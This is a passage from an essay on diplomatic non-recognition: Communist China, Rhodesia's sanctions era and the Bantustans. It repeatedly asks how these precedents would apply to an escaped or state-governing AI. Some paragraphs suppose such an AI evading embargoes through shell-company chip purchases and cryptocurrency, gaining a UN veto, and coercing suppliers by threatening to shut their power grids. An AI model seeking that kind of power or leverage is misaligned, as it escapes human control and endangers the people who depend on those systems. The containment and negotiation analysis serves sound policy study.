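Nobody disputed that China was a state. It had helped to found the United Nations in 1945 and held a permanent seat on the Security Council. The governments in Beijing and Taipei agreed that there was only one China and that Taiwan was part of it, but each claimed to govern all of it. A 1977 editorial in Papers Past noted that Taipei still made this claim, so a country that recognised Taipei was taking sides in a civil war.

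The nearest parallel to the People's Republic would be an AI governing an existing state whose former ministers had fled to a province it did not control. Other countries might hope to trade with the AI while still recognising the ministers. An AI that ran a large economy could make that difficult by setting the same condition as Beijing, which in 1949 offered diplomatic relations only to governments that would break with the Nationalists.

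Snow, an American journalist who had interviewed Mao in the 1930s, counted sixteen governments that promptly recognised Beijing. The United States withdrew its officials in protest at the treatment of Americans in China. By Snow's account, there were signs by late spring 1950 that it might let Beijing take China's UN seat. Then North Korea invaded the South in June, and Chinese troops entered the war against the Americans in October.

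### The reasons for refusal

The State Department published its fullest defence of the policy on 11 August 1958. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on this memorandum, it began as a paper for the Canadian government, whose prime minister had raised the question of recognition with President Eisenhower. The department expected Communist rule in China to pass one day. It then stated what the United States was trying to do, in a sentence that Snow quotes: "By withholding diplomatic recognition from Peiping it seeks to hasten that passing." (Peiping was the Nationalists' name for Beijing.)

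Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had given the supporting reasons a year earlier, in a speech published as the State Department's *Our Policies Toward Communism in China* (1957). Recognition, he argued, would have these effects:

- Mainland Chinese who wanted a different government would lose heart.
- Millions of Chinese living elsewhere in Asia would turn to Beijing for guidance, which would endanger the countries they lived in.
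- The United States would betray Chiang's government, its ally in the Second World War.
- Other Asian governments would doubt American resolve.
- Beijing would probably gain China's UN seat, and with it a veto.

According to an extra paragraph sent only to American embassies, 45 non-Communist countries recognised Taipei and 19 recognised Beijing. If a leading country changed sides, others might follow for fear of being isolated.

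These reasons concern the message that recognition would send, and they would hold no matter how firmly Beijing governed. Dulles knew the regime existed, because it had fought in Korea, but he called recognition "always a privilege, never a right" and denied that control of a country was the deciding test. Eisenhower approved Dulles's speech but raised a question about this point, since the British leaders Churchill and Eden had argued that recognition merely acknowledged a fact. American officials later told The Spectator (1964) that disapproval was not the basic reason for the policy. They said that recognition would mean accepting Beijing's claim to Taiwan and that America's role in Asia was at stake.

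Dulles also cited Russia as an example. The United States refused to recognise the Soviet government for sixteen years, then recognised it in 1933, partly in return for promises to stop subversion and settle debts. Dulles said those promises had proved worthless, so the United States should be more careful with China. One could equally conclude that sixteen years of refusal had neither removed the Soviet government nor secured terms it would keep.

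### The embargo, the fleet and the votes at the UN

The United States banned almost all trade with China in December 1950 and kept the ban until 1971. According to an internal study in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, China and Japan, Volume XIV*, trade restrictions would delay Chinese industrialisation and oblige the Soviet Union to keep bearing the burden of helping its ally. American allies at first controlled exports to China more strictly than exports to the Soviet Union, but Britain dropped the extra controls in 1957 and others followed.

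President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait when the Korean War began, and in December 1954 the United States signed a treaty to defend Taiwan. In an instruction held by the University of Maryland, Washington told American missions that it would keep the island out of Communist hands "even at the risk of war" and help Taipei keep its prestige in international bodies.

Every year from 1951 to 1960, the United States persuaded the UN General Assembly to postpone the question of who should represent China. *The U.S. and Diplomatic Recognition* (1961) records the margin shrinking from 44–29 in 1959 to 42–34 in 1960. Washington changed its method in 1961, when the Assembly agreed that any change in China's representation was an "important question" requiring a two-thirds majority. Because of this rule, Beijing did not get the seat in 1970, when it first won a simple majority,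 by 51 votes to 49.

Taipei's lead in recognitions was disappearing over the same years.

| Country | Recognised Beijing | Terms or sequel |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | October 1949 | Signed an alliance with Beijing in February 1950 |
| Britain | January 1950 | No exchange of ambassadors until 1972 |
| Egypt | May 1956 | Broke with Taipei |
| France | January 1964 | Taipei broke off relations two weeks later |
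| Canada | October 1970 | "Takes note" of Beijing's claim to Taiwan |
| Italy | November 1970 | Also took note of the claim |
| Japan | September 1972 | "Understands and respects" the claim |
| United States | January 1979 | "Acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan |

Britain gained little from recognizing the People's Republic early. Documents on Irish Foreign Policy dates the recognition to 6 January 1950, and a May 1950 report in Papers Past noted that Beijing had still not accepted it after four months. Beijing objected to Britain's consulate on Taiwan and its votes at the UN. France gave Washington some warning before recognizing the People's Republic. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1964) describes a visit from the French ambassador on 15 January, twelve days before Paris announced its decision.

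### Resolution 2758

In November 1970 the New Zealand newspaper The Press, in *One China, or two?*, doubted that Beijing could win the UN seat the following year, or for many years, unless it accepted the idea of two Chinas. Beijing won the seat eleven months later without accepting that idea.

On 25 October 1971 the United States asked the UN General Assembly to treat the expulsion of Taipei as an important question, which would have required a two-thirds majority. The motion lost by 59 votes to 55. The Assembly then adopted Resolution 2758 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Letter Dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General* (1971). The two-thirds rule might not have prevented the expulsion, since 76 is 68% of the votes cast for or against, though some delegations may have joined the winning side once the outcome was clear.

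The resolution accepted Beijing's representatives as the only legitimate representatives of China at the United Nations and expelled Chiang's. China had been a member since 1945, so the Assembly changed only who held its seat, although the heading of the American Institute in Taiwan's *U.N. Resolution 2758* (1971) describes the vote as one to "admit" Communist China. Because the Assembly was not admitting a new member, it did not need a recommendation from the Security Council, and the United States could not use the veto with which it later blocked Palestine's admission.

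An AI that took over an existing state would benefit from the same rule. If the state was a permanent member of the Security Council, a majority in the Assembly could help the AI gain a veto, and no other permanent member could block the Assembly's vote. Governments that wanted to keep the old representatives would have to win that vote every year.

### What the refusal achieved

Refusing recognition did not hasten the end of Communist rule in China. Mao's government survived a famine that killed tens of millions of people and the political violence of the Cultural Revolution. Diplomatic isolation never seems to have seriously threatened it.

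US non-recognition did not make China weak or cautious. China fought a border war with India in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964. By 1979 more than a hundred governments recognised it, while only about twenty still recognised Taipei.

The refusal was more effective at helping Taipei, which kept China's UN seat and veto for 22 years. American pressure probably accounts for much of that time, given how close the votes became. But the American fleet and the defence treaty did more than recognition to keep Beijing from taking the island. After the United States withdrew recognition in 1979, Taipei survived with American arms and the protections of the Taiwan Relations Act.

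Before Dulles gave his speech, Bowie, the department's head of policy planning, had separated the question of recognising Beijing from that of isolating it. In *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Policy Planning*, he agreed that the United States should not recognise Beijing yet, because it lost "little or nothing" by refusing. But he objected to the campaign to make everyone else refuse, because it used up favours that the United States needed elsewhere and would make Beijing's eventual victory look like an American defeat. He proposed moving gradually towards a policy of two Chinas, under which most countries would recognise both and Taiwan would keep a place in the UN. Dulles asked whether this meant giving up a fight for what was right because they were sure to lose. Bowie replied that a general may withdraw in one sector to win the campaign.

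Bowie expected the UN majority to collapse "before long". He was right about the outcome, but the majority held for another fourteen years. In 1971 the United States proposed seats for both governments, much as he had suggested, but too late for the Assembly to vote on it. An earlier attempt might also have failed, because neither government would accept two Chinas. In a memorandum of September 1958, also at the University of Maryland, the Chinese Foreign Ministry favoured staying out of some international bodies so that their members would blame Washington for China's absence.

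Scholars disagree about whether the United States missed a chance in 1949 and 1950. Nancy Bernkopf Tucker argued that Secretary of State Dean Acheson was moving towards recognition until the Korean War stopped him. The political scientist Thomas Christensen thinks recognition could not have made the two countries friends but might have kept them from fighting each other in Korea. Chen Jian, working from Chinese sources, denies there was any such chance, because Mao had already sided with the Soviet Union and found American hostility useful for mobilising the country.

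The policy's defenders also argue that pressure helped to divide Beijing from Moscow. Gordon Chang has shown that American officials hoped for this in the 1950s, and Shu Guang Zhang argues that the embargo strained the alliance by making China depend on Soviet aid. The two governments quarrelled openly from 1960. Ideology and border disputes also divided them, so the embargo probably explains only part of the split. Withholding recognition explains less, since the United States could have recognised Beijing and still refused to trade with it.

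### Talks between governments that did not recognise each other

In early October 1950 Premier Zhou Enlai warned that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed into North Korea. He had no direct line to Washington, so he gave the warning to the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. American officials distrusted Panikkar and treated the warning largely as a bluff. They might have misjudged a direct message too, but the choice of messenger made the warning easier to dismiss.

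Regular talks began in Geneva in August 1955 between the American ambassador to Czechoslovakia and the Chinese ambassador to Poland. That September they reached their only formal agreement, on letting civilians go home. It consisted of parallel announcements in which each government stated its own policy, rather than a treaty signed by the ambassadors. Britain and India helped the citizens concerned. Dulles later accused China of breaking its promise to release the Americans it held. He also wanted both sides to renounce force over Taiwan, but Beijing would not.

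Both governments argued about status even when they agreed to meet. The talks lapsed in December 1957 because the United States offered a diplomat below the rank of ambassador and Beijing refused to deal with him. At the end of June 1958, Beijing gave Washington fifteen days to resume the talks. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the dispute, Dulles blamed the delay in appointing an ambassador on "the Chinese Communist blast of yesterday". The talks resumed in Warsaw that September, while Chinese guns were shelling islands that Chiang's troops held. Papers Past's *Soft Response* reported the White House's condition that the talks should not prejudice Nationalist rights.

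Contacts outside the talks ran into similar trouble. In August 1957 the State Department allowed 24 news organisations to send correspondents to China but would not give Chinese reporters visas in return, and Beijing rejected the offer.

American and Chinese ambassadors had met 136 times by 1970. Most meetings produced nothing, but in June 1962, when Beijing feared an invasion from Taiwan, the American ambassador in Warsaw told his counterpart that Washington would not support one. Few outsiders could have conveyed this convincingly, because China had to know that the assurance came from the government protecting Chiang.

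Richard Nixon had said in 1960 that the American position would change only when Communist China's policies did. As president he wanted China's help against the Soviet Union, and he sent some messages through Pakistan for more secrecy than the Warsaw channel allowed. He visited Beijing in February 1972. The following year each country opened a liaison office in the other's capital, with diplomatic immunity and an experienced ambassador in charge. These offices were embassies in almost everything but name, and Taipei's embassy in Washington stayed open. In 1977 the Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Diplomacy and the Two Chinas* argued that nobody in Washington could list a tangible benefit of breaking with Taipei.

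President Carter recognised the People's Republic with effect from 1 January 1979, and the United States agreed to end its defence treaty with Taiwan. Beijing still did not renounce force against Taiwan, although Washington had been asking it to since 1955.

### What a channel to an AI would need

An AI that controlled a country's power stations, or could shut down other countries' hospitals, would be too powerful to ignore whether or not anyone recognised it. Governments would end up talking to it, which they could do without recognising it, and they might have to start during a crisis, as Washington did in 1950. If the AI governed an existing state, that state's embassies could carry the messages, but an AI without territory would have no ambassador to summon.

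In 2026, Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, proposed preparing for an escaped AI. The Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises his argument that separate national or corporate reactions would be dangerous. He wants a UN-backed framework with agreed warning signs, crisis triggers and shutdown measures, and a single authorised channel for communication and containment. He bases his case for early action on existing principles of international law, such as due diligence and preventing cross-border harm.

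A single channel would make it harder for an AI to play governments off against one another. But no treaty could stop an AI from writing to every minister and company director in the world. A workable rule would be that no promise to the AI binds a government unless its appointed negotiators confirm it through the channel. Governments could agree to this rule in advance and tell the AI about it.

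Truby asks who could legitimately speak for humanity. The Security Council is an obvious candidate to appoint the negotiators, but a permanent member that hoped to use the AI for itself could veto the appointment. A government whose hospitals were failing might also refuse to wait for the UN. It would be sensible to choose the negotiators and agree on the limits of their authority before an emergency.

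Identifying the AI would be harder. Washington knew that the Chinese negotiator in Warsaw spoke for Beijing because Beijing had appointed him, whereas anyone can send a message and claim it came from an AI. A digital signature would show only that the sender held a particular cryptographic key, not that the AI's other copies would obey. Negotiators could ask for proof of control, such as having every copy stop attacking a certain power grid during an hour the negotiators chose.

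They would also need protection from the AI, which Truby expects to reason and persuade better than any human team. The Warsaw format offers some, because the ambassadors largely read out prepared statements and referred new proposals to their capitals, so neither had to answer on the spot. Talks with an AI could similarly use plain text on an isolated computer, and people who never exchanged messages with it could make the decisions. This process might be far too slow for the AI, and also for the humans during an attack.

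If governments tried to contain an AI by cutting its network connections, they could also cut the channel over which it might agree to stop. That channel would therefore need its own connection, able to carry short messages but not a copy of the AI. It would also need a backup, because a single line can fail or fall under the AI's control. Nixon had several channels to Beijing and could switch when one did not suit him.

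## Southern Rhodesia, refused by every state from 1965 to 1979

Southern Rhodesia, the British colony that is now Zimbabwe, declared independence in 1965. No government ever recognised it as a state, whereas sixteen had promptly recognised the People's Republic of China.

The colony had governed itself since 1923. Only about one in twenty of its people were white, but whites controlled the legislature under the 1961 constitution because few Africans met the income, property and education requirements to vote for most of its members. Britain would not grant independence without progress towards majority rule. On 11 November 1965 the prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence anyway. The British governor announced the same day that Smith and his ministers had ceased to hold office, but they ignored him.

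### What the Security Council required

The next day the UN Security Council, in *Security Council resolution 216* (1965), condemned the declaration and called on all states not to recognise or assist the "illegal racist minority régime". Eight days later, in *Security Council resolution 217* (1965), it added that the declaration had "no legal validity". It told Britain to put down the rebellion and asked other states to do their utmost to break off trade, including oil supplies. Britain had already ruled out force. In January 1966 its prime minister, Harold Wilson, suggested that sanctions might end the rebellion within weeks.

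An oil pipeline ran to Rhodesia from Beira, a port in the Portuguese colony of Mozambique. In April 1966 the Council therefore called on Britain, in *Security Council resolution 221* (1966), to stop tankers carrying oil to Beira for Rhodesia, by force if necessary. The Royal Navy patrolled the approaches to Beira until 1975. But the resolution covered only that port, so oil could still reach Rhodesia through South Africa or Mozambique's other main port, Lourenço Marques.

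Binding sanctions began in December 1966. Under *Security Council resolution 232* (1966), UN members had to stop buying Rhodesia's main exports, among them tobacco, chrome, asbestos, copper and sugar, and stop supplying it with arms, aircraft, motor vehicles and oil. In May 1968, *Security Council resolution 253* (1968) extended the ban to nearly all trade, investment and air travel, with exceptions for medical supplies, schoolbooks, news material and, in special circumstances, food. Members also had to turn away most travellers with Rhodesian passports. Security Council Report's *S/RES/253* notes that the Council set up its first sanctions committee to monitor these measures. According to Econlib, the Council imposed mandatory sanctions on only one other country, South Africa, before the 1990s.

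Smith proclaimed a republic in March 1970. On 17 March, Britain and the United States vetoed a draft Security Council resolution, the first veto the United States had cast. The next day the Council adopted a weaker text, *Security Council resolution 277* (1970), which turned its earlier call against recognition into a binding decision. The resolution also required members to sever diplomatic and consular relations with Rhodesia and asked them not to recognise the acts of Rhodesian officials, even in their courts. By then states had refused to recognise Rhodesia for more than four years, so the binding rule cannot explain their earlier refusal.

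South Africa and Portugal had the strongest reasons to support Smith, but neither recognised his government. South Africa kept a diplomatic mission in the Rhodesian capital, traded freely and sent police to help fight African guerrillas. It probably saw little to gain from recognition because it already had the trade, and recognition might have brought sanctions on South Africa itself. For similar reasons, an AI's best supplier might sell to it without recognising its legal standing.

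### Why Rhodesia was not a state

Rhodesia met the Montevideo criteria better than some United Nations members, so declaratory writers looked for a further requirement. In the 1960s the British lawyer James Fawcett proposed that a new state must not rest on the systematic denial of civil and political rights. That requirement would seem to disqualify apartheid South Africa, which was undoubtedly a state. Crawford's test of legality avoids this problem because it concerns only how a new state comes into being. Rhodesia fails the test because Smith's declaration of independence denied a colonial people self-determination.

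The resolutions fit this explanation fairly well. The Council condemned Rhodesia's declaration because a racist minority had made it, and it invoked the General Assembly's 1960 declaration on the independence of colonial peoples. Within nine days, before most governments had much chance to consider recognition, it also denied that Rhodesia's declaration had any legal validity.

Constitutive writers say more simply that Rhodesia was not a state because nobody recognised it. They need no extra criterion, but they still have to explain why governments thought recognition would be wrong. Oppenheim's version of the theory does not explain this, because it set no conditions. Kelsen's version can explain it, but only if the legal conditions for statehood include self-determination, in which case it relies on the same criterion of legality as Crawford's account.

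Because the refusal was unanimous, the case cannot settle which theory is right. If South Africa had recognised Smith's government, Rhodesia would have been a state in relation to South Africa according to Kelsen, but not a state for anyone according to Crawford.

In April 1979 Rhodesia held an election in which most African adults could vote, and Abel Muzorewa, a black bishop, became prime minister. Some American and British politicians wanted to accept the result. But whites kept 28 of the 100 seats, enough to block changes to key parts of the constitution, and they still ran the army, the police and the civil service. The main guerrilla movements took no part. No government recognised the new regime. An AI might likewise hold an election on its island while keeping control of the police and a veto over constitutional change. Foreign governments applying the test of legality would have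 to judge whether the inhabitants had a real choice, and honest observers could disagree, as they did in 1979.

### *Madzimbamuto* and the judges of a rebel government

Inside Rhodesia, the refusal to accept Smith's government raised the question of whether anyone had to obey its laws. Five days before Smith declared independence, the lawful government had detained Daniel Madzimbamuto without trial under a state of emergency that expired on 4 February 1966. Only Smith's government had tried to renew it, so Madzimbamuto's wife asked the courts to declare that his detention was now unlawful.

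Two Rhodesian judges held that the new constitution was unlawful, but that necessity required them to enforce the emergency regulations because Smith ran the only effective government. In January 1968 the appeal court went further, holding that a government in actual control could do anything its predecessor could lawfully have done. The court also found a defect in the regulation used to detain Madzimbamuto. According to *The Privy Council and the Gentle Revolution*, the government remedied the defect and his detention continued.

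His wife then appealed to the Privy Council in London. Smith's government no longer accepted the court's jurisdiction and sent nobody to argue its case. In *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke*, four of the five judges decided in her favour in July 1968. They reasoned as follows:

1. The British Parliament was still sovereign in Rhodesia. By convention it did not legislate on the colony's internal affairs without consent, but a convention does not limit its legal power.
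2. A foreign court can accept that one government rules in fact and another in law. A court of the territory itself has to choose, because two rivals cannot both be its lawful government.
3. A successful revolution can become lawful, as had happened in Uganda and Pakistan, where the new rulers had no rival left. Britain was still trying to regain control of Rhodesia, so Smith's government was not lawful.
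4. There might be a principle that judges should enforce a usurper's laws to preserve order. But no such principle could override Parliament, which had authorised an order making those laws void.

Lord Pearce dissented because he thought chaos would follow if judges ignored every act of the government in control. He would have upheld acts that the ordinary running of the country required, provided they did not impair citizens' rights under the lawful constitution or directly help the rebellion. The US Supreme Court had drawn a similar line after the Civil War in *Texas v. White*, which treated Confederate Texas's laws on marriage, inheritance and property as generally valid, but not acts that furthered the rebellion. The majority in London replied that the American judges had been settling private claims after a war had ended, whereas Rhodesia's rebellion was continuing.

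Lord Pearce's test is attractive for birth certificates and land sales, but he thought it also covered Madzimbamuto's detention without trial. If an AI ran the police, courts could use the same test to uphold much of what it did in the name of public order.

The ruling did not free Madzimbamuto. In Rhodesia it may have strengthened Smith's position, because the local judges could no longer claim to serve the old constitution while enforcing his laws. Two resigned, and the others accepted his government as lawful. They had already allowed the government to hang three men in March 1968, after the Queen had reprieved them.

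The third step of the Privy Council's reasoning would help a state that had lost territory to an AI. Britain had ruled out an invasion, but its sanctions were enough to show that it was still trying to regain control. A parent state could therefore use limited measures such as sanctions to keep the AI's government unlawful in its own courts. Judges on the island might face the same choice as those in Rhodesia, although the AI could avoid the problem by replacing them with software.

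### *Adams* and the invalid divorce

The refusal caused trouble outside Rhodesia for people who had no part in the rebellion. Hansard (1970) records the Attorney-General's account of Mrs Adams, who obtained a divorce in Rhodesia in April 1970 and wanted to remarry in England. In July the High Court in London refused to recognise the divorce. The judge who granted it had joined the Rhodesian bench in 1968, under Smith's constitution, and the government later told the House of Lords that he was "no judge at all" in English law (Hansard, 1970).

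English law sometimes upholds the acts of an official whose appointment turns out to be defective, to protect people who relied on him. According to the summary of *Adams v Adams* (1971), this rule did not cover a Southern Rhodesian judge because an official needs some apparent title to his post, and the defect in this judge's appointment was notorious. The court also found no sign that anyone had applied the rule to a usurper's officials during a rebellion. The case comment *De Facto Officials and "Usurpers"* describes the decision as taking the Privy Council majority's view a step further.

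A couple divorced in Rhodesia could now still be married in England, depending on which judge had signed the decree. Judges appointed before the declaration of independence could still act lawfully, at least until Rhodesia became a republic in 1970. Mrs Adams's barrister, Michael Havers, a member of parliament, compared this to a lottery. He told the House of Commons that about 30 people were in her position and that every other country had so far accepted such divorces.

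Parliament let British courts hear new divorce cases from people who had lived in Rhodesia, once they had spent six months in Britain, but it did not validate the Rhodesian decrees. The Attorney-General expected 20 to 25 people a year with Rhodesian divorces to want to remarry. The measure did not cover wills, adoption or guardianship, and a spouse whom the Rhodesian court had found at fault might still have no grounds for a British divorce.

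The Supreme Court of New Zealand took a more practical approach in *Bilang v Rigg* (1971), which concerned the estate of someone who had died in 1969 without a will. An official whom Smith's government had appointed in 1966 had named the executor, and the court gave effect to the executor's appointment. This seems the better result, since refusing to honour a divorce put no pressure on Smith. It also fits the exception that the International Court of Justice made for births, deaths and marriages in Namibia a few months later.

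### Growth under sanctions

Sanctions cut Rhodesia's exports by more than a third in 1966, but the economy then recovered. The Cato Institute (1985), an American think tank that doubted the value of sanctions, cites figures from Robin Renwick, who headed the British Foreign Office's Rhodesia department. Real output grew by 6% a year between 1965 and 1974, enough to make the economy about two-thirds larger. The value of exports more than doubled between 1968 and 1974.

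These figures are less impressive than they look. The population was growing by more than 3% a year, so output per person rose by less than half as much as total output. The export figures start from a very poor year. The Cato Institute also quotes an estimate by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott that sanctions cost Rhodesia "just" $130 million a year, but that was more than a tenth of the roughly $1 billion the economy produced annually when sanctions began.

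Part of the growth came from factories that made goods Rhodesia could no longer easily import. Hoogvelt and Child (1973) compared the blockade to wars and depressions, which, according to one theory of development, help poorer economies by loosening their ties to richer ones. An AI's territory under embargo might also start making goods it used to import, though probably not advanced chips.

Evading sanctions was expensive because middlemen charged for their risk. Rhodesian exporters had to sell below the world price, and importers had to pay above it. If sellers give up a share *d* of the price and buyers pay a premium *p*, each unit of exports buys (1 − *d*)/(1 + *p*) of what it bought before. With a discount and a premium of 10% each, the country gets about 18% less for its exports. The 10% figures are illustrative, since the real terms varied by product and traders kept them secret.

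Most of the trade went by rail through South Africa and Mozambique, where false papers could pass off Rhodesian tobacco or chrome as local products. Oil came in through the same countries. A British inquiry under Thomas Bingham reported in 1978 that subsidiaries of Shell and BP had helped to supply Rhodesia. For part of that time the French company Total delivered the oil, and the British companies supplied Total's customers in South Africa in exchange. British officials knew of this arrangement while the Royal Navy was still stopping tankers off Beira.

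The United States broke the sanctions openly. After voting for the 1968 ban, it bought chrome from the Soviet Union instead. In 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which stopped the President from banning imports of a strategic material from a non-Communist country while allowing them from a Communist one. American companies bought Rhodesian chrome and other minerals legally from 1972 until Congress reversed the policy in March 1977.

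### Why white rule ended

Smith's position began to weaken in April 1974, when a coup in Lisbon brought down the government that had kept Portugal fighting for its African colonies. Mozambique became independent in June 1975. Its new rulers let Rhodesian guerrillas operate from their territory, and in March 1976 they closed the border to Rhodesian trade. Rhodesia now depended on South Africa for nearly all its routes to the sea.

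The war, which had intensified in December 1972, spread across most of the country and killed at least 20,000 people. Military call-ups took white men from their jobs for months each year, and many families emigrated. Economic growth stopped after 1974, when higher oil prices and a world recession added to the damage.

South Africa had meanwhile begun to see the war as a danger to itself. Its prime minister, John Vorster, hoped for better relations with black-ruled states and did not want Soviet or Cuban forces to have a reason to intervene. He withdrew the South African police in 1975. The following year Rhodesian goods piled up on South African railways, and fuel and ammunition arrived more slowly. In March 1976 Smith said he did not expect to accept majority rule in a thousand years. In September he met Vorster and the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, in Pretoria, and within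 a week he publicly agreed that it would come within two years.

Historians disagree about how much sanctions contributed to the result. The sociologist Johan Galtung argued in 1967 that they had united white Rhodesians behind Smith, and the Cato Institute doubts that they contributed much to his fall. William Minter and Elizabeth Schmidt replied in 1988 that the effects of sanctions built up and became serious once the war was consuming foreign currency and manpower. The historian Alois Mlambo considers sanctions a very significant factor alongside the war and international pressure, but not the most important one.

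Mlambo's view fits the dates best. Rhodesia's economy grew for nine years under sanctions, and the government gave way on majority rule about two years after the coup in Lisbon. That suggests the war and the loss of Mozambique mattered more than sanctions. But Vorster could exert so much pressure in 1976 partly because sanctions had left Smith without another supplier. With open access to foreign loans, arms and markets, Rhodesia could have resisted South Africa for longer.

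The effect of non-recognition alone is hardest to see before 1979. It gave other countries a reason to maintain sanctions, but it did not stop South Africa from trading with Rhodesia or fighting alongside it. In 1979, Muzorewa's government badly wanted recognition and an end to sanctions, but Britain would grant neither without a settlement that included the guerrillas. Commonwealth governments pressed Britain to keep to that condition, and the parties began meeting at Lancaster House in London that September.

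Because no state had accepted Rhodesia's independence, Britain still had legal authority there. In December 1979 Muzorewa's parliament voted to return the country to colonial status, and a British governor, Lord Soames, arrived to supervise a ceasefire and an election. Each side could submit to him without surrendering to the other. Robert Mugabe's party won the election, and Zimbabwe became independent on 18 April 1980. If Britain had recognised Smith's government years before, it might have arranged some other interim authority, but the guerrillas and the white government would also have had to agree on what that authority should be.

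### Who would be an AI's South Africa?

Refusing to trade with an AI would work only if its important suppliers also refused. Kakutani (2017) argues in *MNC Decision Making under Sanctions* that companies trade with a sanctioned country when the extra profit outweighs the penalties they expect. An AI could offer very high prices, so the penalties would have to be large and detection likely.

Governments could watch chip makers most easily, because there are few of them and all have valuable customers to lose. Resellers would be harder to police, because a shell company could claim to be buying chips for an ordinary data centre and then send them on, much as Rhodesian traders disguised their goods with false certificates of origin. A chip embargo would also work slowly. Rhodesia needed a constant supply of oil, but an AI with a large stock of chips could run for years, even as some failed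 and the rest fell behind its rivals' chips.

An autonomous AI under sanctions would benefit most from the help of a government with its own chip industry and a Security Council veto, because that government could supply the AI and block sanctions against itself. South Africa, which traded with Rhodesia despite the sanctions, had no veto. But Britain, which had large investments in South Africa, protected it from economic sanctions that might have stopped that trade.

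Electricity would matter sooner if an AI's island imported its fuel or drew power through a cable from a neighbour. Whoever controlled that supply could stop the computers within days or weeks. The patrol off Beira shows the risk of blocking one route while leaving another open. An AI without territory would depend chiefly on any data-centre company still willing to rent it machines.

Payment is probably the easiest of the three to replace, since an AI could use cryptocurrency. If exchanges refused to handle its money, its costs would still rise, as Rhodesia's did when it had to trade through middlemen, but a single honest exchange could not shut it down by refusing.

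An AI governing an existing state might already own its suppliers. If it took over a country that made advanced chips, an embargo could hurt the countries imposing it more than the AI. Some governments would bear these losses before others. Zambia, which had relied on Rhodesian railways and coal, suffered badly from the sanctions, and the Security Council repeatedly asked other UN members to help it. A country whose hospitals used the AI's services would quickly need similar help.

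South Africa eventually turned against Rhodesia because supporting it had become dangerous. Governments trying to isolate an AI should therefore consider its main supplier's interests as carefully as the AI's own. They could offer to replace the supplier's lost income, or persuade the supplier that the AI threatened it too. The AI could resist in ways that Smith could not. It could make the supplier dependent on it, for instance by running the supplier's power grid, and then threaten to shut the grid down if deliveries stopped.

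An AI also might not face anything like the guerrilla war. Smith's government needed white men as soldiers, and they could emigrate, whereas an AI that relied on drones would lose little if its human supporters left. Without an armed opponent at home, it might face only sanctions, as Rhodesia mostly did until 1972, when its economy was still growing.

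## South Africa's Bantustans, recognised by almost no one

The Bantustans, or homelands, were ten territories that South Africa's white government set aside for black people. Between 1976 and 1981 it declared four of them independent. South Africa recognised the four, and they recognised one another, but no other country did. Rhodesia's government had no lawful origin but controlled its territory, whereas the Bantustans lacked real independence as well as a lawful origin.

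### Turning citizens into foreigners

Under apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation, only white people could vote for the national parliament in the 1970s. Mali's delegate told the UN General Assembly (*42nd Plenary Meeting*, 1976) that a 1936 law reserved 13% of the land for black people, who made up four-fifths of the population. The government used this land for its homelands policy, which was meant to answer the complaint that most South Africans had no vote. The reasoning was that if black people were citizens of other countries, they could vote there, and South Africa would owe them no political rights. Connie Mulder, the minister in charge, told parliament in February 1978 that the policy's logical conclusion was that no black person would have South African citizenship.

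Parliament took South African citizenship from many black people in stages, which the Supreme Court of South Africa's *Tshwete v Minister of Home Affairs* (1987) sets out. A 1959 law divided black people into national units by language and culture. A 1970 law made every black South African a citizen of a homeland, assigning people to one if they were born there, spoke its language or had a relative from it. They kept their South African citizenship until their homeland became independent, when the independence law took it away.

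| Homeland | Nominal independence | Main language | Population in 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transkei | 26 October 1976 | Xhosa | 2.3 million |
| Bophuthatswana | 6 December 1977 | Tswana | 1.3 million |
| Venda | 13 September 1979 | Venda | 0.3 million |
| Ciskei | 4 December 1981 | Xhosa | 0.7 million |

About 4.6 million people lived in the four territories in 1980, but roughly eight million lost their South African citizenship, because the laws also covered people living outside them. Having two Xhosa homelands also fitted badly with the theory that each language group was a nation.

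Stephen Tshwete, a former political prisoner, was born in the Transvaal and lived outside Ciskei's borders, but he became a Ciskeian in December 1981 because he spoke Xhosa. In November 1984 the South African government withdrew his exemption from the rules for foreigners. He then needed a permit to keep living in his home and a visa to return to South Africa if he left. In 1987 the court ruled that he could stay without a permit because he was already living there lawfully when he became a foreigner, but it upheld the visa requirement. It noted that other states had not recognised Ciskei but considered this irrelevant to his case.

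### Resolution 31/6 A

The UN General Assembly (1976) declared Transkei's independence invalid in Resolution 31/6 A, on the day it took effect. The Assembly called on all governments to deny Transkei any form of recognition, to have no dealings with it or the other Bantustans, and to stop their citizens and companies from dealing with them. The vote was 134 to none, and only the United States abstained.

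Governments agreed about recognition but much less about trade and travel. The American delegate said his government would have supported a resolution limited to recognition and official contacts. He objected that banning private dealings was a kind of sanction, which was a matter for the Security Council, and that it would be unwise to cut off black South Africans whom the policy had assigned to the homelands. Several governments that voted in favour also had difficulty with this ban. Canada would not interfere with Canadians abroad unless the Council imposed mandatory sanctions. The nine members of the European Community reserved their freedom to deal with practical and legal problems concerning the territory and its inhabitants.

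The draft had also accused South Africa of trying to deprive millions of people of their citizenship. Its sponsors removed those words shortly before the vote and said the substance had not changed.

Lesotho, a small country entirely surrounded by South Africa, faced economic pressure for refusing to recognise Transkei. It complained that South Africa had closed border posts on the Transkei side to force it to deal with the new government. In December 1976 the Security Council commended Lesotho's refusal and appealed to other states to help the country. A country that wanted recognition for an AI entity it had created could put similar pressure on its weaker neighbours.

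### Constitutions, armies and South African money

Each of the four had a constitution, a flag, courts, an army and passports. Transkei's parliament had about as many chiefs as elected members, and its constitution forbade judges to question the laws parliament passed. The Ciskei High Court began its judgment in *African National Congress (Border Branch) and Another v Chairman, Council of State* (1991) by stating that Ciskei had become "an independent and sovereign State" ten years earlier. The government in that case had come to power in a coup.

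South Africa paid most of the homelands' costs. For Transkei, estimates of its share range from well over half of the budget to about 85%, depending on whether Transkei's portion of South African customs duties is counted as its own revenue. Bophuthatswana had platinum mines and casinos and relied less on grants. All four homelands used the South African rand, and South Africa trained their armies and supplied many of the officers.

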